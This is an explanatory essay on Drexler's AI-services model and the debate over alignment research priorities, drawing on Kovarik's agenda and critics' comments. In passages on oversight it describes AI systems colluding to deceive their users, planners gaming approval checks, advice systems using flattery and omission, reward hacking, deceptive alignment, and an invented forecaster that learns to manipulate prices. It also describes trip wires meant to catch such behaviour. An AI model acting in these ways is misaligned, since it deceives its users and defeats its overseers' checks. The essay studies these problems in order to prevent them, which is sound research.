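# What the AI-services model implies for alignment research priorities

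## The services model and the argument from it to research priorities

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), or the services model, is a picture of how very capable artificial intelligence could develop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that AI able to outperform people at every task would come as a growing collection of services, each performing some task for a client. Most earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI had assumed instead a single machine that pursues its own goals. People who want advanced AI to be safe have limited time and money, and what they should study depends partly on the kind of system they expect.

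### Alignment research and the unified agent

Alignment research here means agent alignment, which is research on making a capable, goal-directed AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety research is much broader. The international statement *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) begins with risk assessment, which covers topics from audit techniques to the risk of losing control of a system. It then covers how to build trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, which starts with defining a system's purpose. Its successor, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out of a meeting in May 2026 and takes account of the spread of autonomous AI agents and growing misuse.

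The worry behind agent alignment goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could produce a cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the threat at length. In the standard version, one system improves itself until its abilities exceed those of human civilisation, then acts on the world to pursue some goal. Theorists usually model such a system as a rational agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected number. A goal of unlimited scope gives it reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more capable, because these help with nearly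 any other aim.

A unified agent is a single, broadly capable AI system that pursues goals in the world over long periods. Drexler calls this an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The case for putting agent alignment first is that if the first superintelligent system is a unified agent, its designers have to get its goals right before they let it act, and they have no comparable machine to help them or to restrain it.

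"Agent" on its own is a much wider term. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) was inclined to apply it to any system that is best thought of as directed toward goals and that also plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car qualifies, but it is not a unified agent because its task ends once it has taken a passenger to an address.

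### Services in place of a single agent

In the services model, a service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The client may be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, perception is a service to the part that plans the route.

Drexler started from the AI products of his day, such as translation, speech recognition, image recognition and search, which engineers built separately and combined into larger systems. No collection of such products amounts to general intelligence, because someone will eventually want a task done that none of them performs. Drexler therefore adds a service that develops new services. He argues that general intelligence is an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities. A computer system develops a new capability by implementing a program that provides it, and the program that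 does the implementing can stay unchanged.

Suppose a hospital wants software for a task that nobody has automated. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification. Others propose designs, then train, criticise and test candidate systems before release. Once the product is in use, other services monitor it and feed corrections into the next version. No component has to do all of this, and the components that develop the product need not have its medical skills. The hospital still gets what it would have wanted from a general-purpose agent. Drexler said in London that the comprehensive range of services in CAIS takes the place of the general intelligence in AGI.

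He applies the same approach to AI research itself. He argues that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks step by step. The AI research tasks that machines do not yet perform are human tasks, so people will be able to automate those too, and each advance will speed up the next. By 2017 researchers had already used machine search to find better neural-network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define the space to search. If taken far enough, this automation could be as explosive as the process Good imagined, without any system having to modify itself. One program might search for architectures while another designs chips, and their results would improve the technology that all the systems use.

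This depends on distinguishing competence from learning, which go together in people but can be separated in machines. A released AI system can be fixed software that learns nothing while it works. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. The developer pools the experience of *N* cars, trains an improved driving system centrally, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. Gathering a given amount of experience then takes about 1/*N* of the time that one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/*N*. The cars improve with each release but don't learn between releases.

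Translation is his main example of how much a service could know without becoming a unified agent. A translation system takes in a text and returns a text. Knowing chemistry helps it translate a chemistry textbook, and knowing history and human motives helps it translate a novel, so the best possible translator would have superhuman knowledge of the world. But its job would end once it had produced the translation. The job doesn't require it to rank future states of the world, so there is no long-term plan that would use this knowledge.

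Drexler cites Google's neural translation systems of the time. One network with 278 million parameters handled twelve language pairs, and inside such networks sentences with the same meaning clustered together whatever their language. He takes this as a sign that the systems had learned to represent meaning largely independently of any one language, yet they still only translated. The engineers didn't need a formal definition of translation to keep the systems within bounds, because the training data, the objective and the limits on computation defined the task. Building a translator is also a service, since it has a beginning and an end. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

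In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set the two pictures side by side. The main contrasts, slightly reworded, are these:

| | Unified agent | Services model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | A distinct AI agent | A network of services |
| Standard for judging an action | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
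| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | Better, more focused performance |
| Source of recursive improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research |
| Pace of a takeoff | Abrupt and autonomous | Managed, possibly fast |
| Developers' experience | Without precedent | Extensive, built up in steps |

### The descriptive claim and the prescriptive claim

The slides describe the framework as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI development already follows the services pattern and will continue to do so up to superintelligent capability. The prescriptive claim is that developers should keep to the pattern because it is safer and sacrifices little speed or efficiency. Drexler makes both claims and calls it fortunate that they agree, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they are already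 doing.

His wording sometimes combines a forecast with a weaker claim about what is possible, as when he writes that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" precede agents of the same level. "Readily could" commits him only to saying that this order is an option, which somebody would still have to choose.

If the forecast is right, AI companies will build services without being persuaded to, and effort should go to the problems that widespread services create: component failures, unintended behavior when services are combined, and deliberate misuse. If the forecast is wrong but the recommendation is sound, the urgent task is to keep developers on a path they would otherwise leave. That requires development guidelines, service architectures that can compete with unified agents, and rules or incentives against building such agents. Someone who accepts the forecast but doubts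 the recommendation, because many interacting services may be no safer than one agent, would study those interactions.

### The argument to priorities

In the preface to his report Drexler draws a general moral. Problems about what AI systems might choose to do look "relatively tractable", and questions about what people might choose to do with AI come to the fore. One can spell out the step from there to research priorities as follows:

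1. General capability at a superintelligent level arrives first as services.
2. Unified agents add little value to what services already provide.
3. Bounded services are easier to make safe than unified agents.
4. Therefore safety effort should shift from agent alignment to service reliability, governance of use and the prevention of dangerous agents.

Service reliability here means research on making individual services, and systems composed of them, behave predictably and stay within their tasks. Governance of use means the rules, institutions and defences that affect what people do with AI capabilities. The premises are Drexler's, but the conclusion goes further than his own advice, which is to keep studying agents while broadening safety research beyond them.

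He bases the order of arrival on the logic of the standard story. A system that can improve itself must already be good at developing AI. Its developers will have worked with weaker predecessors, and they could apply this skill to ordinary AI research, one task at a time, before anyone builds it into an agent.

Drexler argues that agents add little value because people want AI to perform particular services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. No single service of this kind requires every competence at once, and the development services can supply any that is missing. He concludes that military and economic competition creates demand for the services but not for combining them in a single agent. Critics expect integrated systems to perform better.

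The safety premise rests mainly on an argument about optimisation. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation makes systems with bounded tasks safer, whereas writers on unified agents tend to see it as more dangerous. Perfecting a design for one job removes what the job does not need, which is why a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. If developers limit an objective in space, time and scope, and penalise computation and side effects, then stronger optimisation leaves less room for capabilities outside the task. Developers also control what enters and leaves a component, even when they cannot interpret its internals, and a component cannot pass on information it does not have. They can test each component separately, freeze it, and have independent systems criticise its output. A self-modifying agent that performs all the components' functions itself offers far fewer places to intervene.

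Drexler's argument gives agents little practical value, but preventing dangerous ones is still a priority because he expects scientific curiosity and the old dream of AGI to keep people trying to build them. Services that can develop any AI system can also develop a unified agent, so progress in services makes building one easier. He considers it likely that someone will realise AGI "unless actively prevented". Work on reliability and governance addresses other hazards he lists: coupled services could show agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, bad actors could gain better tools, and some services could please their users while harming them.

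The three premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because they describe AI systems, whereas a priority is a claim about where additional effort does the most good. *My research agenda and work*, an alignment researcher's statement of method, partly connects the two by proposing that accurate predictions of how people will try to align AGI would let researchers use limited time and effort efficiently. A prediction about the form of AI justifies a shift of effort only with further assumptions about timing, transfer and neglectedness.

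How much agent alignment research can wait depends partly on the interval, if any, between very capable services and very capable unified agents, which could be ten years or a week. If the interval is long, researchers could leave much of the work until superintelligent services can help with it, and governments could use the same services to prepare defences. If it is near zero, nobody would have time to benefit from services coming first. The length of the research also matters, because if agent alignment takes twenty years of work, much of that work has to start before the services exist.

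Transfer is the degree to which safety research on AI services also makes unified agents safer, and vice versa. One proposal Drexler favours is a model that learns from news, history, fiction and law to predict whether people would approve of an action. Developers could use it to check the plans of a service or a unified agent. If most safety research transfers this well, it makes little difference which kind of system a researcher has in mind. If little of it does, each person who moves from agents to services takes attention away from agent problems, and the argument works only if there is reason to think those problems can wait.

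A problem's neglectedness is how little effort others would put into it if one did not contribute. A company that sells translation has to make it work, and Drexler himself expects conventional concerns about safety and reliability to drive efforts to make systems more predictable. The more closely the services model fits what companies do voluntarily, the more they will spend on making services reliable, and the weaker a safety researcher's reason to work on the same problem. The argument therefore holds only if the work it recommends is neglected, and more neglected than agent alignment.

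The debate has run for years. LessWrong's index of posts on the model, *AI Services (CAIS)*, has entries from 2019 to January 2026, when Owen Cotton-Barratt published a guide to reading Drexler. Drexler accepts the premises, and in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* he restated the model for the age of large language models, describing general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Others accept the premises in part. They agree that services will come first but expect unified agents to overtake services, so they keep agent alignment on the agenda. Those who reject the premises dispute the forecast. For example, a participant in the discussion of Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) thought that AI had already moved substantially toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

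## Drexler's own advice: broaden safety research, keep the study of agents

In his 2019 report, Drexler advises safety researchers to broaden their work while continuing to study how to align agents. He expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he accepts the rational agent with a utility function as a natural model for some of them. But he thought this model had received too large a share of attention, because safety researchers had mostly studied single, general-purpose systems with little internal structure. He wanted them to look as closely at how developers build AI and at what happens when they combine many components.

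Drexler thinks that if AI automates AI research, capabilities and their risks may arrive sooner than people expect. He does not argue that the services model gives the world more time. The possibility of faster progress makes him see ordinary hazards such as unpredictable failures, criminal use and economic disruption as more urgent, and extreme risks from autonomous systems as more credible. However, he thinks developers who work with services have better means of avoiding those extreme risks.

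### What the study of agents still contributes

Drexler asks researchers who study agents to do five things. The first is to better understand how to give a utility-directed agent a bounded task, so that developers can safely build more kinds of agent. The second is the traditional work of aligning utility functions with human values, which would let developers use such agents for less bounded tasks. The third is to find out which combinations of design and task lead to the classic dangers, and the fourth is to find out when evolutionary pressure could produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents. The fifth is to explore how access to very capable services could avert or reduce the dangers from agents.

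Only the work on utility functions and human values is agent alignment in the usual sense. Drexler's discussion of medical research shows why he gives it a limited place. He starts with an example from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler would avoid giving any one system the whole goal. Separate systems would develop techniques, run experiments and model biological processes, while regulators, reviewers and physicians kept their present roles. Each system would still need limits on its own task, and research on bounded objectives would help developers set them. He thinks it wise to avoid the problem of general value alignment until somebody has solved it. The problem therefore remains a research topic but becomes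 less urgent, provided nobody gives an agent the broad goal in the meantime.

The point about evolutionary pressure applies to the services themselves. Drexler warns that competition for demand can favour appealing advice over good advice. Suppose several companies sell advice systems, customers keep the one they like best, and companies copy the versions that sell. Over time, the surviving systems may behave as if they were trying to keep their customers, although no developer gave them that aim. Someone who has studied strategic agents is more likely to recognise this behaviour.

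Drexler wants agent research to find safe ways of using agents and to identify hazards, including tightly coupled systems for AI development whose parts might together act like an unsafe agent. He also calls for design research on how to make systems as stable, reliable and transparent as their use requires. Designers need both kinds of research because no sharp line separates agents from other systems. If an engineer connects a planner, a long-term memory and a program that can spend money, the result may start to pursue something nobody intended, even if she calls it a service. She can learn how to build and test the connections from design research, and what to look for from agent research. Drexler does not say how much weight each should get, so his text supports broadening the field but does not settle how many researchers should change focus.

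### Early work and interim guidelines

For the near term, Drexler recommends differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He highlights work on concrete problems in AI safety, predictive models of human approval, and capabilities that could help detect bad actors. Detecting bad actors is as much a security problem as a machine learning problem, and its inclusion fits his view that the harder questions concern human choices.

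Drexler also gives a longer list of topics for study, including models of how AI research becomes automated, the conditions under which composite systems misbehave, and the incentives developers would have to break safety guidelines. The list also includes models of unitary agents, as guides to what could go wrong in systems made of many parts.

Drexler also suggests studying what later developers will know. The builders of very capable AI will have watched weaker versions succeed and fail, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Researchers today can predict roughly what subjects those lessons will cover, though not the lessons themselves. Drexler asks them to examine how past technologies surprised their makers and how much warning the makers had. The results would help show which safety problems can wait for people with better information. He cautions, however, that existing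 hardware may already be powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI once someone writes the software, in which case change could come faster than in any earlier technology.

His proposal for interim safety guidelines is modest. When he wrote, he considered AI research free of catastrophic risk, partly because the systems were weak and partly because of how developers worked. The guidelines would write down the helpful parts of that practice:

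- Try out families of architectures on many tasks, and learn what kinds of surprise to expect.
- Build for a bounded task, then test and validate the system before release.
- Use distinct modules, which engineers can understand and replace more easily than one undivided system.
- Keep the systems that develop AI separate from the products they make.

Researchers would give up very little by agreeing to this, and they would have an answer when the public asks whether their work is safe. Drexler also hopes that developers and safety researchers who have drafted and revised easy rules together will agree more readily on strict ones later.

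This plan needs time to work. Guidelines that only ask for current practice cannot restrain a company whose practice changes, and Drexler acknowledges that the bar was low because there was no danger. He skipped the chapter on guidelines, along with several others, in his 2023 review of the report, though he wrote in it that language models had made the risks from AI services more concrete and urgent. His advice on guidelines, which was the easiest to follow in 2019, therefore rests on a description of AI that he has not updated.

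### How an approval model checks a plan

Drexler's approval model would learn from existing records to predict whether people would approve of an action. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that most writing describes what people do and what others think of it. For situations nobody has written about, Drexler suggests an online challenge where people try to fool the model with difficult cases. Its wrong answers would show where it needs more training.

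Suppose a city asks a planning service to reduce delays on a main road. The check could work as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The planner proposes three plans. The city could retime the traffic lights, ban private cars from tomorrow, or fell a row of old trees to make room for another lane.
2. A separate program predicts the consequences of each plan.
3. The approval model reads each plan with its predicted consequences and estimates the share of residents who would approve. It gives 90% for the lights, 5% for the ban and 50% for the trees.
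4. The system drops the ban and passes the plan for the lights to the city's engineers. It asks officials about the trees.
5. The officials' answer joins the training data, so similar cases will need less of their attention.

Drexler expects such a model to predict what people care about more reliably than what they will decide. In the example, the model can predict that residents will have strong feelings about old trees even if it can't predict how they would vote. When concern is strong and approval is uncertain, that is the signal to ask someone.

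The approval model can judge only the consequences it is given. If the new light timings send lorries past a school and the program in step 2 misses this, the estimate stays at 90%. Drexler makes the same distinction between predicting an event and predicting what people would think of it. The check is therefore better at catching perverse plans than at catching mistaken predictions. It would reject a plan to clear the road by sending drivers false flood warnings, because the objectionable part is in the plan itself.

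A planner could also learn to please the approval model. Drexler discusses a related problem with advice. Let *p* be the probability that a client accepts a piece of advice and *v* the benefit if the client does. A system trained to maximise *p* × *v* can raise its score by using flattery or omission to increase *p*, without increasing *v*. Drexler proposes optimising *v* alone, the expected result given acceptance, so that persuasion doesn't raise the score. A planner trained to get high approval scores is likewise rewarded for describing its plan in whatever words score best.

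Deciding whose approval counts is harder. Drexler thinks the criteria may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but could be intractable for plans with broad effects on human affairs. People have different preferences and also approve or disapprove of each other's. He admits that the classic problems of value alignment return for these broad plans. An approval model would reduce some of them, such as the danger that a system follows an instruction in a way that defeats the instruction's purpose.

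Drexler connects this research with Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate highly. A general model of approval would give these agents a first estimate for actions no overseer has rated. He also connects it with Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that have little effect outside their task, because a model of what people judge important helps define which side effects are significant.

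In 2023 Drexler reported that language models already provided models of human approval. He wrote that an AI system that at least attempts to serve people can consult such a model and conclude that nobody wants to be made happy by forced brain surgery. The attempt to serve people matters because a system without that aim can predict disapproval perfectly and still go ahead. Developers therefore have to place the approval check outside the planner and give it the power to stop a plan. The remaining research is mostly about how to build that arrangement and keep it working under pressure.

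### Preventing agents that add little value

In a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler warns that somebody will probably build a unified agent unless others prevent it. The two claims are compatible because the title is about what most buyers need, while the warning comes true if even one group builds such an agent. Suppose a hundred groups could build one, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Better services would increase the number of groups able to try.

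If services can do everything useful that a unified agent could do, preventing the development of such agents is also easier. A ban would take nothing of value from law-abiding companies, and governments could agree on it more easily than on banning a profitable product. Drexler applies this reasoning to unsafe development generally, which he regards as a bad-actor problem where safety hardly slows anyone down. If he is wrong about the value of agents, ordinary companies have a motive to build them, and everyone who obeys a ban gives up something valuable.

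A reader of the 2023 review objected that although services may supply everything the productive economy needs, an individual who wants more money would still value an agent that earns it with hardly any supervision. Drexler's own text lends this some support, since he mentions money-maximisers as an example of agents that people might build on purpose and that would present particularly difficult problems. His argument about value shows that customers can do without unified agents, but it gives weaker grounds for thinking that owners wouldn't want them.

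Drexler says little about how prevention would work. Guidelines could discourage responsible developers from building dangerous agents, and detection could find some of the agents that other developers build, but both require a description of what makes an agent dangerous. Drexler concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he calls for a better understanding of the preconditions for risk. Regulators and auditors would need the agent research that he wants to keep, especially the work on which designs become dangerous with which tasks. Prevention would be harder if researchers dropped that subject because services had made agents unnecessary.

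Drexler relies on other measures as well as prevention. He expects very capable services to help with controlling agents and to prepare defences against agents that nobody controls. On this view, prevention is partly a way to gain time, and the effort it deserves depends on how much others can do in that time.

### The 2023 review and the open agency

By the 2023 review, Drexler's views on the technology had changed more than his advice. He described his reframing as "additive rather than subtractive" and wrote that he took the importance of agent-focused concerns for granted. He still believed that researchers had given the idea of a superintelligent agent too much weight and that this had skewed alignment research.

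Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many distinct ones. In his view this still suits the services model, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular job through further training and prompts. But he conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his earlier argument that fitting every ability into one agent would be harder than developing the abilities separately. He wrote that general agents may be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he considered their development likely even though services had reduced their value.

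Drexler also worried that a language model, which can imitate many kinds of human characters, could readily act out the worst behaviour that people attribute to AI agents without having any lasting goal of its own. It remained true in theory that services need not be agents, but he called the news from language models "far from reassuring".

These concessions may weaken the case for shifting effort away from agent alignment. If suitable prompts can turn a general model into an agent, very capable agents may soon follow very capable services, so work on aligning them could not be put off as long. Drexler did not draw this conclusion or change his advice, but he did offer another reason to keep funding agent research. He expects research motivated by worries about unitary agents to keep helping developers make bounded models that are helpful and harmless, which would make it useful even to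 someone who thinks only services matter.

A few months earlier, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) had turned the services model into a proposal for organising large tasks. An open agency combines human guidance with AI systems in separate roles. To plan and build a factory, for example, several systems might propose designs and criticise each other's. People would choose a design, and other systems would carry out the work, report on it and audit the results. Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles, not the systems that fill them. The same language model could draft a plan and, running separately with different instructions, look for its faults. Drexler can therefore keep the division of labour from 2019 but drop the assumption that each service has its own narrow technology.

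An alignment method that fails once in a hundred cases could lead to disaster if the system is a unified agent with wide powers. In an open agency, a bad proposal still has to get past critics and a human decision. Drexler describes this as using alignment techniques in a "relatively fault-tolerant context". This is a reason to work on methods that are imperfect but good enough to be useful in such a setting, provided that the other checks do not fail at the same time.

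In an agency, the planner has to hand its plan to others in a form they can read, whereas an agent's plan may stay hidden inside it. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* was not persuaded by this contrast. The reader expected designers of unitary systems to make them write out their plans too, and thought a written plan was not enough in either case. In the reader's view, researchers should also use interpretability, which means examining a model's internal computations to find out what it is doing. If the reader is right, the main advantage of an agency is that someone else receives the plan and can refuse it, and both designs need interpretability research about equally.

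Speed is another difficulty, because the proposal fits quick decisions by one person less well than long projects that require several skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Another reader of the 2023 review argued that a hostile agent could observe and react faster than an agency, so defenders would want aligned "guardian" agents that can keep up. Drexler's 2019 report partly addresses this by noting that people can choose a strategy at their own pace and approve rapid responses in advance, as they do in nuclear planning. But the machines that carry out those responses would still act without a person in the loop. Somebody has to make sure they do what their owners intend, which is close to the work agent alignment researchers already do.

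### What the newer essays ask for

Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, with essays from 2024 onwards, covers AI safety, software, national strategy and cooperation between rivals. Its most direct advice for safety researchers is in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), which argues that aligning superintelligent entities is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is unnecessary because an agency can supply the same capabilities without such an entity, and insufficient because careless or malicious people could still deploy something harmful even if others had solved the technical problem.

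Yet Drexler also calls further progress in alignment "extraordinarily important". One reason he gives is that people will need capable AI tools to keep the world safe, and well-aligned tools do their jobs better. In 2019 he valued this research because it would make agents safe and identify hazards. The newer reason supports work on making existing models follow instructions and report honestly more than it supports the search for a guarantee that one superintelligent entity will behave well.

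In the essay, he mainly asks for more study of how to get safe results from AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The usual objection is that clever systems would collude to deceive their users, but Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion hard to sustain. They can use many systems with different training and opposed tasks, limit the channels between them, and have each answer questions without memory of earlier rounds. A single critic is then enough to expose the deception. Drexler says that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him, in a conversation around 1990, to publish the idea.

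The argument rests on elementary game theory and on comparisons with auditors and competing firms. It justifies running experiments, but it cannot show how models that share most of their training data would behave. Drexler lists similarity between systems among the conditions that help collusion. Developers now adapt many services from a few general models, so it is a practical research question whether they can make those services different enough to discourage collusion.

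Drexler also writes that people who want restrictions on AI development should not base their case on the assumption that humanity needs a breakthrough in alignment to survive. He compares this with claims that leading anti-nuclear campaigners exaggerated the risks of reactors in order to oppose nuclear weapons. The arms race continued, he says, while public fear held back a useful source of energy. The comparison is a warning about unintended effects. It doesn't show whether alignment breakthroughs are necessary, which depends on whether agencies work as he expects.

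The newsletter also offers technical researchers targets for faster development. In March 2025 Drexler proposed large knowledge models, which keep knowledge in explicit representations that developers can update, instead of spreading it through opaque parameters. He also expects AI to write software together with mathematical proofs that the code does what it should. A checker can accept or reject such a proof whether or not the system that wrote it is trustworthy, so this is a small example of his general approach.

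*Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings together twenty-seven of the essays. Drexler used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify and summarise their main ideas, then directed the revisions and edited the result. He wrote it more for policy analysts and planners than for AI researchers. He wants them to explore how rival states could verify each other's conduct and how they could move, step by step, from an arms race to a stable defence. Much of this depends on structured transparency, negotiated arrangements that reveal particular information while protecting other secrets. Analysts can prepare such options before their leaders approve of them, so the plans are ready if a crisis changes official policy.

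In this synthesis, Drexler accepts that the AI systems themselves still pose real risks, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the job, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training while having other aims. He calls these engineering and governance problems rather than inevitable results of capability. Agent alignment researchers study the same problems. On these, he disagrees with them more about how deep the cause lies than about whether anyone should work on a remedy.

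In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter asked why Drexler's predictions should interest anyone after what the commenter considered an extremely poor record of long-term forecasting. Another replied that Drexler had almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies would arrive and was worth reading for what might be possible. Drexler presents his newer work in much the same way. He assumes that things turn out well and reasons backwards to what this would have required. This can uncover options that a forecaster would miss. But a researcher choosing between a year on verification and a year on agent alignment still needs some estimate of how likely each is to matter, which a list of possibilities does not provide.

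## Studying systems of many AIs instead of one

Drexler's 2019 report gave researchers many topics but few definitions precise enough for a mathematical model. In *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, Vojta Kovarik (2020) writes that he and five colleagues set out to choose one technical problem from the services model and study it in detail, but found that they did not know how to define the basic concepts, how to model a problem, or even what the problems were. He therefore wrote a longer introduction to the subject that takes a whole system of services as its object of study.

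### Tasks, services and the links between them

Kovarik extended Drexler's model in two ways. Drexler focuses mostly on services that together match a general intelligence, but AI could transform the world before its services are that complete, so Kovarik included less capable systems. He also included people, because he expects even very advanced AI services to remain closely tied to human work, and he treats companies and public institutions as clusters of services carried out by humans. Studying only the software would miss much of its effect on the world.

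The first difficulty was saying what a task is. Kovarik informally defined a task as a starting state of the world and one or more acceptable end states. A system accomplishes the task by turning the starting state into one of the end states. Building a house, for example, turns an empty plot into a plot with a house on it. In the discussion below the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this definition is far too broad. It also covers becoming supreme ruler of the world and twitching at random.

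Kovarik was willing to call twitching a task, though one that nobody would pay for. He suspected the problem was the word "service". One system might build a house by asking the client routine questions, picking a standard design and calling on other services to carry it out. Another might do the same job the way an agent would. Both start with the same plot and produce the same house, so the definition doesn't distinguish them, because it leaves out how they get there. Drexler's limits on time and resources would exclude a system that sought to rule the world if they were tight enough, but how tight they need to be is a question for a formal model. Shah thought the two definitions together missed the essential difference between a service and an agent.

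The document also offers a simple abstract model. Each service takes inputs, produces outputs and has a loss function, a measure of how badly it has done that training tries to reduce. The outputs of some services become the inputs of others, and people can supply some of the services. Shah noticed that the document introduces this model but doesn't use it. Kovarik replied that he had not meant the text to focus on the model, and that he cared as much about his classification of research questions. One distinction it makes is between problems that involve a single human and those that involve many.

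A small invented example shows what the model can express. A shop orders its bread with the help of three AI services and a manager:

| Service | Inputs | Output | Loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Past sales, weather | Loaves the shop will sell tomorrow | Squared gap between forecast and sales |
| Orderer | Forecast, bread in stock | Order to the bakery | Cost of leftover bread, plus lost profit if the order falls short of the forecast |
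| Checker | Forecast, order, past sales | "Normal" or "unusual" | Share of past orders it labelled wrongly |
| Manager (a person) | Orders labelled unusual | Approval or a different order | Nobody has written one down |

Each day's sales go back to the forecaster, which closes the loop.

Suppose 120 customers a day want a loaf, but for the past month a fault at the bakery has limited deliveries to 100. The bakery repairs the fault. The forecaster's data only contains daily sales of 100, so it predicts 100, and the orderer requests 100 loaves. The shop sells all of them. The forecast matches sales, no bread is left over, and the order looks normal, so the manager never sees it. The system will keep ordering 100 loaves a day, and 20 customers will keep leaving without bread.

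This is error propagation, one of the problems on Kovarik's list. The forecaster passes its mistake to the orderer, whose order produces the sales figures that seem to confirm the forecast. An engineer who tested each service against its own loss function would find no fault.

Correlated failure is another item on the list. Say the forecaster badly misjudges demand on one day in ten, and the checker overlooks a bad order on one day in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if the developer trained both on the same sales records, and those records omit local festivals, they may fail on the same days. In the worst case, both fail on one day in ten, and the checker gives the shop no protection.

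Now suppose the owner also lets the forecaster set the price of bread, without changing its loss function. The forecaster can then reduce its error either by predicting better or by choosing prices that make sales easier to predict. If it sets the price so high that nobody buys bread, for example, it can perfectly forecast zero sales. Training would therefore push it toward controlling customers, even though nobody asked for that. Kovarik lists the undesired appearance of agency among the technical problems. A model with explicit inputs and loss functions at least helps researchers see where to look for it, which in this shop is the new link between the forecast and the price.

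The list also covers changes in a system's environment, its components or its users. A manager who has approved hundreds of harmless warnings may stop reading them, and the human service is then no longer the one the designers tested.

### Whose problems these are

Shah had expected questions specific to AI but found unemployment, system maintenance, blackmail and side-channel attacks, in which an intruder extracts secrets from physical traces such as a computer's power use. These looked to him like parts of one question about how to design a good society that can handle new technology. He thought the problems were worth studying, but he would look for economists and political theorists to work on many of them. He wished the document had been written without AI safety researchers in mind.

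Another commenter, Michael Dennis, thought the whole attraction of the services model was that it turns many safety problems into problems of making a good society, including societies made up only of AI systems. People have long experience with the human version. Human societies did not work well by default either, but took a lot of effort and often failed, and researchers might learn from that record. But Dennis disagreed about who should do the work. Laws, norms and contracts restrain people because people respond to them in certain ways, and somebody would have to build AI systems that interact in a similar way. He thought a person who did not understand how AI systems behave would have no hope of doing this.

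Kovarik suggested that Dennis and Shah had different situations in mind. In his view, Dennis was thinking about parts of the system that consist mostly of AI, which need AI researchers working with experts in whatever field is being automated, while Shah was thinking about how the human parts of society cope with automation. Kovarik agreed with Shah that AI researchers are the wrong people to ask about unemployment. He also told Shah that a draft review of the document made it seem to contain no technical problems, even though error propagation, correlated failure and unintended agency were all on the list. Shah accepted the point and added correlated errors to the examples in his review, but kept his conclusion that such a broad agenda calls for many fields.

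The bread shop example supports both of them. Fixing the first failure takes a statistician more than an AI researcher, since statisticians knew long before AI that sales figures understate demand when the shelves are empty. Fixing the forecaster that learns to set convenient prices takes someone who understands training. Shah's objection therefore limits how many AI safety researchers should change subject because of the services model, but it isn't a reason to ignore the problems.

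As part of his plan, Kovarik proposed that people who know both AI risk and another field explain how the two connect, so that existing research communities could take over some of the problems. He thought AI ethics was a prime candidate, but he wanted only experienced communicators to attempt it, partly because people who first hear a poor version of an idea may dismiss a better one later. He also expected the boundaries between fields to shift. For example, if a city automates some of its policing, some legal questions become partly questions about software.

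Some of his other suggestions would test the premises behind the services model. He wanted researchers to map the hypotheses in Drexler's report and make some of them precise, starting with the claim that nobody will have a compelling reason to replace comprehensive services with an agent. He asked how general-purpose algorithms perform compared with specialised ones, and whether economic pressure favours generality. He also asked whether a formal definition of agency could distinguish services from agents, and what it would then mean to align each. Answers to these questions would help a researcher decide whether to leave agent alignment, so they would be useful even to someone who doubts the rest of the programme.

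### Work that starts from Drexler's model

In his review, Shah observed that the 2019 report had led to little follow-up research. One later example is a student paper from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, *A Proposal for Building Safety Benchmarking Services in CAIS systems* (Lee, 2021), which proposed services that test other services. Before release, these testing services would examine a network's internals, let it make mistakes in simulation, and feed it inputs designed to make it misbehave. After release, monitors would look for patterns of failure so that engineers could freeze a service and retrain it.

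Lee also recommends trip wires, which are weaknesses that engineers plant on purpose. A service that works as intended has no reason to exploit these weaknesses, so if a service does exploit one, the engineers know it is gaming its objective and can stop it. They have to design each trip wire by hand. Lee would put them in simple, low-level services, where a system has fewer possible actions and fewer loopholes to find.

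A project about systems can easily turn into one about components, as this proposal does. Lee writes that freezing services at release keeps errors in one from compromising the others. A frozen ordering service won't learn bad habits from a faulty forecast, but it will still order the wrong amount of bread. The bread shop would pass most of the proposed tests because they check one service at a time.

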